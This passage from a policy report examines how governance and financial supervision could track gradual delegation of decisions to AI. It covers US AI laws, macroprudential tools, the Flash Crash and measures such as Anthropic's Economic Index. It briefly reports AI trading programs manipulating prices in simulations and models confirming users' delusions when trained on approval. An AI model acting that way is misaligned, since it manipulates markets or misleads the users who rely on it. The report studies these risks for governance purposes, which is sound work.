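| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | No. Ordinary purchasing is not a listed use. | No. |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Only if the result was a grave harm to public safety and security. | Only on the same condition. |
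| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | No. The supplier commits the theft, and the model is deceived. | No. There is no incident. |

### Why the American definitions are narrow

Legislators deliberately drew the American definitions narrowly. The California committee did so mainly because of marginal risk, an idea it took from an expert group that Newsom convened after his veto. Under this idea, policymakers were to concentrate on risks beyond those society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. The committee thought each item on California's list met this test because it once required expert knowledge. The test works well for weapons and hacking but badly for delegation, because firms already hand decisions to ordinary software, and AI changes how many they can hand over and how hard it may be to take them back.

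The committee's September analysis describes how widespread use of a few frontier models could make health care and finance vulnerable to a single flaw, and it lists labour market disruption as a systemic risk. The committee still supported a definition that covers neither risk, because it held that the bill should cover only harms that frontier models newly make possible.

Business groups pressed for legal certainty. The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade associations called the July definition contradictory because it listed a single incident alongside a scheme or course of conduct, and they complained that this vastly expanded the bill's scope. Another opponent warned that whistleblowers and regulators could interpret vague terms subjectively. Legislators later narrowed several definitions, and the committee said the changes as a whole were meant to address opponents'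 concerns. It gave no separate reason for removing "scheme, or course of conduct", but the removal matches the trade associations' complaint.

A developer can plan for an event with a date and a list of victims, and a court can decide whether it happened. It would be much harder to say when an economy became too dependent on AI. This argument for a precise definition is stronger for some laws than for others. SB 1047 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, so a vague definition could have kept a product off the market. SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish and follow their own safety plans, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A somewhat broader definition would therefore have burdened developers less under SB 53 than under SB 1047.

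The same business groups objected to a provision in the July bill that let California's Attorney General change the definition of a large developer by regulation. They said it gave an official without technical expertise "unfettered or unchecked authority" over who had to comply. Legislators removed the power and had the Department of Technology recommend changes instead. The department's yearly review leaves out the definition of catastrophic risk, so its recommendations may change which companies the law covers but not which harms they must look for.

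In his veto message, Newsom criticised SB 1047 for ignoring whether a system operated in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. A law based on these facts about how people use a model might have come closer to addressing delegation. SB 53 adopted other parts of his criticism, such as the call for evidence, but it still applies to developers according to computing power and revenue.

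The most difficult problem is proving causation. According to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, the original act held a developer responsible for harm inflicted by another person, such as a customer, only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design or safeguards could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

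This kind of test excludes most structural risks almost by definition, because changing one person or system would not have prevented them. In the purchasing case, a court might hold the developer partly responsible for the supplier's fraud, because the developer could have fixed the model's blind spot. But no change to the model would have made the firms keep their human buyers.

Causation matters most when a law bans a product or makes somebody pay for harm, and much less when a law requires disclosure. Developers in California must submit summaries of their internal risk assessments even if nobody has proved that they caused harm. A legislature could similarly require large firms to report what share of their purchases they approve without human review, and no court would need to decide who was to blame for the total across firms.

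## Financial supervision, where regulators watch the whole system

Financial regulators have long dealt with a version of the purchasing problem, in which every firm passes inspection but the firms together create a danger that none of them can see. Regulators have tools to measure these dangers and legal powers to act on them, and they have started to apply both to AI.

### One bank or all of them

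*Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability* (Crockett, 2000), a speech to banking supervisors, distinguished two aims of supervision. Crockett then headed the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. Microprudential supervision tries to stop individual institutions from failing, mainly to protect their depositors. Macroprudential supervision tries to limit the cost to the economy when much of the financial system gets into trouble at once. Crockett compared the system to a portfolio of securities. A microprudential supervisor checks each security separately, while a macroprudential supervisor looks at how the whole portfolio would perform, which depends on whether the securities would lose value together.

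The difference matters because a sensible step for one bank can do harm if every bank takes it. One bank is right to lend more cautiously in a recession, but if all banks do so, the recession deepens and more of their existing loans go bad. A bank may also be right to sell assets when falling prices have reduced its capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses.

Suppose ten identical banks each have £100 billion of assets and £5 billion of capital, and a rule requires capital of at least 4% of assets. Prices fall by 2%. Each bank now has £98 billion of assets and £3 billion of capital, a ratio of about 3.1%. To get back to 4%, it has to sell £23 billion of assets to repay debt, which leaves it with £75 billion. If only one bank did this, prices might hardly move, but all ten do it, so £230 billion of assets go on sale at the same time. If that pushes prices down by another 2%, each bank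 loses £1.5 billion on the assets it kept. Its capital ratio is then about 2%, which is lower than before the sale, although every bank was trying to follow the rule.

Before the 2008 crisis, banks had more in common than a supervisor inspecting them one at a time would notice. Many held securities built from American mortgages, relied on similar estimates of how rarely borrowers would default, and financed themselves with short-term loans that lenders could refuse to renew. When the estimates proved wrong, the banks lost money and tried to sell the securities at the same time, while lenders stopped lending to any bank that might hold them. Several banks had comfortably met their capital requirements shortly before they failed or needed rescue.

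Crockett had warned that measures of risk tend to look best near the peak of a boom, when the danger is greatest, because asset prices are high and banks have set little aside for bad loans. Similarly, in the purchasing case, the firms' error rates are lowest in the year they depend most on the model.

Crockett also suspected that supervisors concentrated on single banks partly because they tended to "map tools, which necessarily operate on individual institutions, into goals". Six years later, Crockett's successor Knight (2006) found in *Marrying the micro- and macroprudential dimensions of financial stability* that the system-wide view was gaining support but still faced analytical, institutional and political obstacles. Regulators adopted most of the tools for system-wide supervision only after the crisis.

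### Tools for the whole system

In a conventional stress test, regulators estimate whether each bank would survive a given shock. In 2023 and 2024 the Bank of England ran a broader exercise, the system-wide exploratory scenario, with about 50 banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and other firms. The firms first said what they would do in a sudden market shock. The Bank combined their answers, estimated how much those actions would worsen the shock, and asked the firms again. The Bank found that some funds were counting on loans that the banks did not intend to make, which no fund could have discovered by examining its own plans.

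The same procedure would work for the purchasing case. A regulator could ask each firm what it would do if the model were unavailable for a month. Every firm might reasonably answer that it would hire temporary buyers, and no one would learn that there weren't enough buyers for all of them until the regulator added up the answers.

Regulators also require extra capital from the banks whose failure would do the most damage to others. International standard-setters score large banks on their size, complexity, cross-border business and links to other institutions, and on how hard their services would be to replace. The highest scorers must hold extra capital equal to between 1% and 3.5% of their risk-adjusted assets. Crockett raised this possibility in 2000 and called it complicated and controversial. The requirement makes specific banks responsible for a risk that no single bank causes, and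 regulators can impose it without showing that a bank did anything wrong.

Financial supervision later expanded to include outside suppliers. In Britain, the Treasury can designate a company as a "critical third party" if its failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. The Bank of England and two other regulators then oversee the services it provides to the sector. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) lists nine such companies. In July 2026, the Treasury designated the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. In November, it added five companies that supply market data, payments and investment software. The list does not include specialist AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, though banks can use many AI models through the listed cloud companies. Oversight covers only specific services, and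 financial firms remain responsible for the risks from their own suppliers.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Finance also has a well-documented case of delegated decisions interacting badly. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The country's two market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the sequence of events in a joint report that September.

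Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (a type of future on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale went through. It finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size by the same company had taken more than five hours.

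High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long, bought many of the contracts at first. They soon began to sell, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the mutual fund's program sold faster. Under a 9% rule, if 40,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 3,600 in the next. If traders then pass contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 80,000, it sells 7,200, even if nobody new wants to buy. In one 14-second stretch, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

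The price of the E-Mini fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover.

A second crisis hit individual shares. Many firms' trading systems had paused automatically because of the large price moves, and some shares had almost no genuine buyers left. More than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, were made at least 60% above or below the 2:40 p.m. price. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

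The mutual fund's program did what its users had told it to do, and testing it alone would have confirmed that it sold at 9% of volume. The causes are still disputed, however, and misuse may have contributed. Navinder Sarao, a British trader, later pleaded guilty to placing orders he intended to cancel, and American authorities said these orders had helped unbalance the market that day.

The Dow Jones index did not fall by the 10% needed to halt the whole stock market under the rules at the time. Within weeks, regulators introduced circuit breakers for individual shares, which at first paused trading for five minutes after a price moved 10% within five minutes. Since 2013, American exchanges have blocked trades outside a price band around a share's recent average price. They also halt the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7% during the day, and again at 13%, and close it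 for the day at 20%. Exchanges used these market-wide halts four times in March 2020.

A circuit breaker works without anyone establishing who was to blame. But it needs a number everyone can see, a level at which that number is plainly wrong, and people or programs that can make better decisions after the pause.

### How much finance has delegated to AI

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers and behave in markets, survey firms about AI every two years. The 2024 survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, had 118 responses. Three quarters of the firms used AI. Of the uses they reported, 55% involved some automated decision-making, and 2% involved fully autonomous decisions.

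In the survey published in October 2026, 86% of UK financial firms used AI, according to Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026). The survey also covered AI agents, which can act as well as advise. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 80% of firms used agents to support decisions made by people, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy. Only 2% had given agents broad autonomy.

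The 2% in the earlier survey is a share of uses and the 2% in the later one is a share of firms, so neither is a share of decisions. A bank might have 50 uses of AI, one of them a fully autonomous program that screens 10 million card payments a day. If the other 49 each involve 1,000 decisions a day, only 2% of the bank's uses are fully autonomous, but that one use accounts for more than 99% of the decisions.

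Humans still mostly control trading. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article that relays reporting by the *Financial Times*, reports that under 10% of firms expect to let agents execute trades within a year. It also says that institutions including JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs do not let AI decide trades by itself.

International bodies face the same shortage of data. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial authorities in the major economies, published *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2024. The main risks it identified were dependence on a few suppliers, correlated behaviour in markets, cyberattacks, and weak control of models and data. The FSB's follow-up in October 2025 found that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring, held back by inconsistent definitions and figures that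 were hard to compare. In 2026 the FSB recommended 12 practices to firms for adopting AI responsibly.

### Many firms, few models

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which is responsible for the stability of the whole British financial system, explained its concern about shared models in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025). If many lenders rely on the same model components or data, an unnoticed error could lead them all to misjudge the same risk and lend too cheaply to the same borrowers. The committee compared this with the collective mispricing of risk before 2008. Traders with similar models might also take similar positions and then sell together in a crisis, as the ten banks do in the example above. If one widely used model stopped working, many firms might be unable to make urgent payments.

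The surveys give this concern some support. In 2024, the three most common AI model suppliers accounted for 44% of all the suppliers that firms named, up from 18% two years earlier. 凤凰网 reports that in the 2026 survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, and three suppliers accounted for 79% of the reported links for cloud services and computing power. Only 24% of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances about safety.

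Counting suppliers is still an imprecise way to measure the danger. Banks using the same model can reach different decisions if they give it different data and instructions, and rival models can behave alike because their developers trained them on much the same material. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised the problem of overlapping training data in November 2026. The committee also acknowledged that AI could reduce the danger, since it could help firms manage their risks better, and more customised investment products could make their behaviour less uniform.

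Most of the evidence about how AI traders would interact comes from simulations. In a Wharton study, trading programs that did not communicate could still end up manipulating prices as they repeatedly reacted to one another. The Bank of England and the BIS are now running Project Logos, which puts AI agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said in a letter to Parliament, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, that the Bank's simulation work was meant to find the conditions under which agents would herd, and might explore changing the agents' objectives to prevent it.

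The committee has not set a level of AI use at which firms or regulators must act. In November 2026 it judged that the use of agents in systemically important functions was still limited, and asked that safeguards develop as firms give agents more authority.

### What each tool measures and who must act

The four questions have clearer answers for most of these tools than for the model-level ones.

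| Tool | Unit covered | What someone measures | Trigger | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI survey | The financial sector | Shares of firms and uses | None | Nobody |
| System-wide scenario | Many kinds of firm together | Planned responses to a shock and their combined effect | None fixed | Regulators, at their discretion |
| Extra capital | One bank, judged by its place in the system | Size, links and ease of replacement | A set score | The bank |
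| Circuit breaker | One share or the whole market | Price movement | A set percentage | The exchange |
| Critical supplier rules | A supplier's services to the sector | How much firms depend on the services, and how many do | Designation by the Treasury | The supplier |

Only two of the tools, extra capital and circuit breakers, have numerical triggers, and neither trigger measures AI. Circuit breakers would still catch a crash caused by AI traders, because they respond to prices whatever the cause. The survey comes closest to measuring delegation, but it has no trigger and obliges nobody to respond.

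### Applying the example beyond finance

British financial regulators already have authority over some of the delegation discussed earlier. For example, they could order an insurer that lets AI settle its claims to keep enough trained staff to take over during an outage. But their purpose is to keep firms sound, customers fairly treated and vital services running. If the insurer stayed solvent and paid claims promptly and fairly, they would have little reason to object to its staff losing the ability to decide claims. A ministry that sorts applications with AI has no equivalent supervisor, and neither does a manufacturer's purchasing department.

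Financial regulators have the advantage of being able to compel firms to report data, but so far they have mostly not used this power for AI. Banks must report their capital and large exposures. The AI survey is voluntary, as the law firm Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) notes, and only about 100 firms completed the full 2026 version. The committee also warns that AI is hard to monitor because firms use it inside many of their processes, where its effects may not show up in market data or measures of a firm's resilience.

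Adding up returns from every firm, even complete ones, would not reveal how the firms' weaknesses would interact. The BIS's *Making macroprudential concerns operational* (2004) made this criticism of the financial indicators of the time, which it called "micro data grossed up". The published AI figures have the same limitation, since they show that 46% of firms have agents able to act within restrictions, but not how many of those agents run on the same model or deal with one another.

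The largest difference is that people broadly agree on what a financial crash is. Prices collapse, banks fail and output falls. Crockett cited estimates that the direct costs of banking crises had exceeded 10% of national income in more than a dozen cases over 15 years. Nobody has a comparable figure for lost human influence. Financial booms also end, and the losses then show which measurements were misleading. If people gradually lost influence over an economy that kept growing, misleading measurements might never be exposed.

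Financial supervisors already had legal powers and plenty of data, but it took a visible crisis to persuade governments to adopt system-wide supervision, which Crockett had argued for eight years earlier. The rules for critical suppliers are a more hopeful precedent, because Britain adopted them without waiting for a supplier's failure to cause a financial crisis. The process still took five years, from the Financial Policy Committee's recommendation in 2021 to the first designations in July 2026.

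These tools therefore suit sudden shocks from delegation better than gradual changes. A fraud that exploits a shared blind spot, or an outage that stops purchasing in seven firms out of ten, resembles a financial shock, and a regulator could prepare for it by running joint exercises and imposing duties on the main suppliers. A circuit breaker is poorly suited to a slow loss of influence, because there is no price to track and no normal level to return to.

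Bodies other than financial regulators can also compel firms to provide data. Britain's Office for National Statistics can legally require businesses to answer many of its surveys, so it could collect data on the share of purchases that go unreviewed. But it couldn't make any firm change its practices.

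## Measuring delegation to AI directly

A statistical office would have to decide what to count before it could ask firms how much they have delegated to AI. Kulveit and colleagues proposed a list of indicators in *Gradual Disempowerment*. AI companies and statistical offices already publish figures that approximate a few of them.

### The proposed indicators

One proposal is to record AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. National accounts already track labour's share, which in the United States has stayed at around 60% for over a century. They have no category for AI, and statisticians would have to agree on what to include in it.

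Suppose an insurer replaces 20 claims handlers, who cost $1.2 million a year, with a model that costs $200,000 a year. Labour income falls by $1.2 million and the developer's revenue rises by $200,000. If the insurer keeps its prices the same, its profit rises by the remaining $1 million. A statistician could put AI's share at $200,000, the price of the model, or at $1.2 million, the cost of the work it took over. If the developer then halved its price, the first figure would fall to $100,000 even though the insurer still delegated every claim.

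Kulveit and colleagues also want to know what fraction of major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI systems, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. The spending would be easier to measure because many firms' payment systems already log who approved each payment. People could keep disagreeing about which decisions are major, and about whether a board that always accepts the model's advice is still deciding.

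One suggestion for politics is to track how complex legislation is, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand the law. Anyone can do this because the texts are public.

| Proposed indicator | What people already collect | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP | Labour's and capital's shares of income | A line for AI and an agreed definition |
| Major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Surveys of whether firms use AI | A count of decisions and of who made them |
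| Unsupervised AI spending | Payment records inside firms | A total across firms |
| Complexity of legislation | Legal scholars' measures of length, wording and cross-references | A way to separate AI's effect from the older growth of statute books |

None of the four exists as a regular official statistic about AI. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) uses investment, AI adoption, industrial robots, electricity demand and job projections to estimate how far economic activity is passing to machines, because comparable worldwide data on delegated tasks and on people overriding AI systems are not yet available. These figures show that firms are acquiring the means to delegate, but not how much they delegate.

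### Official business surveys

Official surveys mostly measure adoption. According to Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, 13.5% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2024 and 20% did in 2025. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks.

A yes-or-no question about AI use is easy to answer and repeat, but it treats a firm that uses a chatbot to tidy its emails the same as one that lets a model approve all its purchases. It also stops being informative once nearly every firm says yes, which may be when delegation is growing fastest.

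The Census Bureau came closer to measuring delegation in a supplement to its survey in 2023 and 2024, which asked firms using AI whether the technology had taken over tasks from employees. Many said it had, though few reported cutting jobs. British financial regulators go further by asking how much autonomy firms give their AI systems. A general business survey could include a more concrete question, such as how many of a firm's last 100 purchases a person reviewed before payment.

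### The Anthropic Economic Index

Anthropic has published its Economic Index since early 2025, based on samples of how people use its Claude models. For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) drew a million conversations from its consumer service, Claude.ai, and a million records from its API, which firms use to connect their own software to a model, all from one week in November 2025. Claude then sorted the conversations and records by how the user and the model had worked together.

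Two patterns count as automation. In a directive conversation, the user hands over a task and the model completes it with little back-and-forth. In a feedback loop, the user also hands over a task but gives feedback as needed. Three other patterns count as augmentation: learning about a subject, working on a task with the model, and asking the model to check the user's own work. A few conversations fit neither group.

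| Claude.ai conversations | Augmentation | Automation | Directive only |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

Automation rose in the August figures, which suggested that users were quickly learning to hand over whole tasks. About half of that rise had reversed in the November figures, although automation was still more common than in January. Anthropic thought new features such as persistent memory might have encouraged people to collaborate with the model. It had also switched to a newer version of Claude for the sorting, which can change the results slightly. By February 2026, augmentation had risen slightly to 53%, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

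Firms that use the API delegate more. Anthropic classified 77% of this business use as automation in its September 2025 report, and the share was still about three quarters that November. Anthropic (2026) reported that it had fallen sharply by February. But over the same three months, automated sales outreach and trading work, such as watching markets and proposing specific investments, each at least doubled as a share of business use.

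PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified. This is plausible because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had come to account for much of the API sample, and it splits each job into many small requests. Anthropic can analyse API records only as separate pairs of request and answer, so a classifier can't detect whether a pair came from an hour of unsupervised work.

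A shift in the mix of uses can also lower automation's share of conversations even as workers delegate more. Suppose a service has 1,000 work conversations, of which 60% are automated, and 500 personal ones, of which 20% are. Automation's share is 700 out of 1,500, or about 47%. A few months later there are 1,200 work conversations, now 65% automated, and 1,200 personal ones, still 20% automated. The share has fallen to 42.5%, although the number of automated conversations has risen from 700 to 1,020. A similar shift may have affected the real figures, since personal use of Claude.ai rose from 35% to 42% of conversations between November and February.

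Anthropic also has data only on its own customers, so if an insurer moved its claims processing from Claude to another company's model, the Index would show a drop in automation even though the economy was just as automated as before. A firm that runs an openly available model on its own computers may not appear in any developer's figures.

The Index also measures how people hand over a task, not whether they review the result. It counts a directive request as automation even if the user checks the answer line by line, and a long exchange as augmentation even if the user sends the final version to a customer without reading it.

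### The same model with more autonomy

Automation and autonomy are different. A request to translate a paragraph into French is fully automated but leaves the model little to decide. Anthropic therefore added a score, from 1 to 5, for how much decision-making the user leaves to Claude.

In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) found that this score averaged 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, its tool for longer office tasks. About two thirds of the difference arose because people gave the model more freedom on the same kinds of task. For example, a typical blog post took 13 rounds of discussion in chat or Cowork but a single human prompt in Claude Code. The gap was still 0.26 points among conversations that used Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet models.

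This is some of the best evidence that delegation can vary while capability stays roughly the same. But part of the gap may come from differences between users, since people who want to hand over a whole job will tend to choose the tool built for it.

CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, a post in an investment professionals' forum, reports Anthropic's finding that the longest stretches of unsupervised work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. The increase was smooth across model releases, so better models probably weren't the only cause. Experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the model more often.

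A developer can change the amount of human review with one setting. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated check would replace the user's approval of each action by default on most plans. In October, the company said it would extend the change to most of its Claude apps. The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and in Anthropic's tests it caught more dangerous commands than people did.

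If those tests reflect real use, the change made people safer but also reduced human review. The number of human approvals would have dropped as soon as the new default arrived, even though most users had not decided to delegate anything. Anthropic could measure that drop from its own records, but it would be much harder to find out whether users who had stopped approving actions could still recognise a bad one.

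### When nobody has time to read the output

The most direct published measure of delegation inside a firm comes from Anthropic. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August 2026 the company's AI agents were working six hours in interactive sessions for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

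Reading time is a useful measure because it compares the amount of delegated work with people's capacity to check it. If the agents' output doubled and people read no faster, reading it would take the whole week. Any further increase would make full review impossible, however conscientious the staff. Anthropic's employees have responded by building tools that monitor the agents' work, so they increasingly supervise a process instead of reading each result.

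Few firms use AI as heavily as Anthropic, so its figures may not predict what happens elsewhere. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports its economists' interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. They described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces around it. All the companies were Anthropic customers, so the interviews can't show how common these changes are.

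Reduced hiring can make delegation harder to reverse. A firm that stops recruiting junior buyers still has experienced ones, so it might truthfully report that they could take over from the model. A shortage would appear years later, when those buyers retired and nobody had learned the job. An indicator of reversibility would therefore have to count trainees as well as experienced staff.

Asking users about their own skills is of limited use. Anthropic linked about 9,700 survey responses to respondents' use of Claude and found that heavy delegators were as likely as others to report learning more with AI. They were also more optimistic about their pay and job security. But Anthropic warned that people's skills can erode even while they say they are learning. The sample was also far from typical, since about 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American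 workers.

### Loss of influence in conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that AI was weakening people's control over their own beliefs, judgements and actions. It did not measure how much work people hand over. Two of its four authors had also co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

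In the study, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they hold inaccurate beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. Transcripts rarely show what a person's values are, so the study mainly measured the potential for each of these. Examples include a model confirming a user's delusion about a government plot, a user relying on the model to decide who is a good person, and a user sending a partner messages that the model wrote word for word.

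A smaller Claude model first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential. It also rated four factors that might make harm more likely, including dependence on AI and personal vulnerability. When Sharma and colleagues compared the ratings with human ones, more than 95% were within one level. That is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale, because a moderate rating counts as close whether the human rater chose mild or severe.

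Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Users showed signs of having actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and of having acted against their own values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, since people who regret following the model's advice may never return to say so.

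About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, such conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not determine why, and the kind of people who submit ratings may have changed.

Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so developers who train a model on immediate approval may encourage the behaviour. A company can't rely on complaints to detect it either, and the same is true in the purchasing case, where the finance directors are satisfied customers.

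The study would still have found nothing wrong in that case. Its first step would probably have removed the purchasing requests as technical work. More importantly, the directors understand and approve of what they have delegated, so they are not disempowered under the study's definition. Sharma and colleagues say that losing a skill need not disempower anyone, and give the example of a person who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation.

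That view is sensible for one person's life, but it leaves out the mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues fear. They argue that institutions look after people partly because they need people's skills. If so, a population could lose influence by giving up skills that each person was glad to lose. Sharma and colleagues recognise that gradual disempowerment would be more structural and permanent than what they measured. They suggest the two could be linked if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone while producing work that no longer reflects the human members' values.

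### How well a country could cope

The harm from delegation also depends on how well a society can manage when AI fails. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, proposed a way to assess this for a whole country, borrowing methods that governments use to prepare for natural disasters. They sort indicators into three groups:

- vulnerability, the background conditions that make harm more likely
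- coping capacity, the resources for responding straight after a shock
- adaptive capacity, the policies that reduce risk over the longer term

So far they have chosen indicators only for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological attacks. For cyberattacks, a country's reliance on digital services would count towards vulnerability, the supply of security professionals towards coping capacity, and long-term training towards adaptive capacity.

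Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia using public data. They found room for improvement in medical stockpiles, the screening of purchases that could be used to make weapons, and the government's own cybersecurity. They did not calculate an overall score. Their main difficulty was that, without an agreed ideal or comparable scores for other countries, they could not say whether Australia's resilience was adequate.

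The framework would suit the purchasing case quite well. Vulnerability would include the share of purchases that nobody reviews and the share that depend on one model. Coping capacity would include the number of trained buyers who could start within a week. Adaptive capacity might include a requirement that firms practise working without the model. Gandhi and colleagues want to cover more risks, but a version for delegation would need data on human review that countries don't collect.

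The lack of a baseline would be a problem here too, because human review was never perfect. If 70% of a firm's purchases now went unreviewed, that would be a much smaller change if managers used to approve 50% without reading them than if they used to approve 2% that way. Researchers could still measure a baseline in firms that haven't adopted AI, but there are fewer of those every year.

The UK AI Security Institute funds research on this kind of resilience. In October 2024 it opened its Systemic Safety Grants with £4 million for a first round of about 20 projects, at up to £200,000 each. The programme covers the systems and infrastructure in which people use AI, including critical sectors such as health care and energy. Such projects can develop a good measure and test it once, but detecting a slow trend requires repeating the same measurement for years, which is a job better suited to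 a statistical office.

### From an indicator to a duty

American unemployment insurance shows how a statistic can become a governance tool. Under a joint federal-state programme, a state must extend benefits when its insured unemployment rate averages at least 5% over 13 weeks and is at least 20% higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years. People who have used up their ordinary benefits can then receive up to 13 more weeks.

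The programme works because officials calculate the rate in a fixed way, the law sets a numerical threshold, and specified governments have to pay. Published measures of delegation lack at least one of these features, and usually all three. Anthropic can change or discontinue its Index at any time. Eurostat's survey is official and regular, but no level of AI use it records obliges anyone to act. The European rule on business users and Anthropic's threshold for "highly relied on" systems both have consequences, but the rule counts access rather than delegation, and the threshold has no number attached.

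Choosing the number would also be harder. Most people agree that high unemployment is bad, whereas a high share of unreviewed purchases may just mean that the model is good at purchasing. The open research questions that Kulveit and colleagues list include at what point human influence becomes critically compromised and how to distinguish helpful uses of AI from harmful displacement.

A legislature could impose a mild duty without answering either question. It could require large firms that leave more than half their purchases unreviewed to run their purchasing without the model for one day a year and report what went wrong. The 50% threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but setting it wrong would inconvenience each firm for only a day a year, and the reports would provide evidence for a better one.

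## Proposals to govern beyond the model, and the case for staying with it

A rule requiring large firms to practise working without AI would apply to a model's users, whereas most proposals for governing advanced AI apply to the developer. Goemans and colleagues set out a range of alternatives in June 2026. Most of the group work at Google DeepMind and the rest at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and one member is Dafoe, who co-wrote the 2019 essay on structural risk. They want to keep model-level governance but add rules for systems, companies, agents and cloud providers, and make society more resilient, though their main reason has little to do with delegation.

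### Capability from outside the model

Goemans and colleagues argue that an AI system's abilities increasingly come from what people add to a model after its developer has trained it. They call these improvements non-model gains and describe three kinds.

An inference gain comes from letting a model do more computation before it answers. With one such method, the small open model Qwen3-4B performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. A systems gain comes from connecting a model to tools or scaffolding. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gives a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its type to find a previously unknown security flaw. An asset gain comes from something the developer doesn't have, such as a government's classified data.

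All three make pre-release tests less reliable, because a developer can't try every scaffold its customers will invent. Developers can partly adapt by estimating what someone with a given budget and amount of time could get out of a model, and by retesting it when outsiders publish a better technique.

Non-model gains and structural risk are both problems for model-level governance, but solving one would not solve the other. In the purchasing case, a developer could predict every inference, systems and asset gain perfectly and still have no reason to expect unreviewed approvals to rise.

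Goemans and colleagues cover diffusion effects in a brief separate discussion, along with robots and models that keep learning after release. They expect these effects to grow as more capable systems spread, and think the harm will depend partly on each sector's rules and society's resilience. They also say diffusion is hard to forecast because even its present state is hard to measure. Yet when they call for better measurement of non-model gains, they name inference, systems and assets but not diffusion.

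They describe diffusion as producing a "collective capability". That description fits many trading agents that together move a market better than it fits the purchasing case, where the main change is that firms lose the ability to buy things without AI.

### What the alternatives could do about purchasing

A software company might build a purchasing system on top of the model and sell it to other firms. Goemans and colleagues would ask the company to test for dangerous capabilities only if its system were much more capable than the underlying model, as a coding assistant might be. A system that approves invoices would not need this testing. But a legislature could require purchasing software to record whether a person opened each invoice before payment. Those records would show how often people do so, which nobody knows now. Regulators would still have to find all the relevant suppliers,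 which Goemans and colleagues expect to be difficult.

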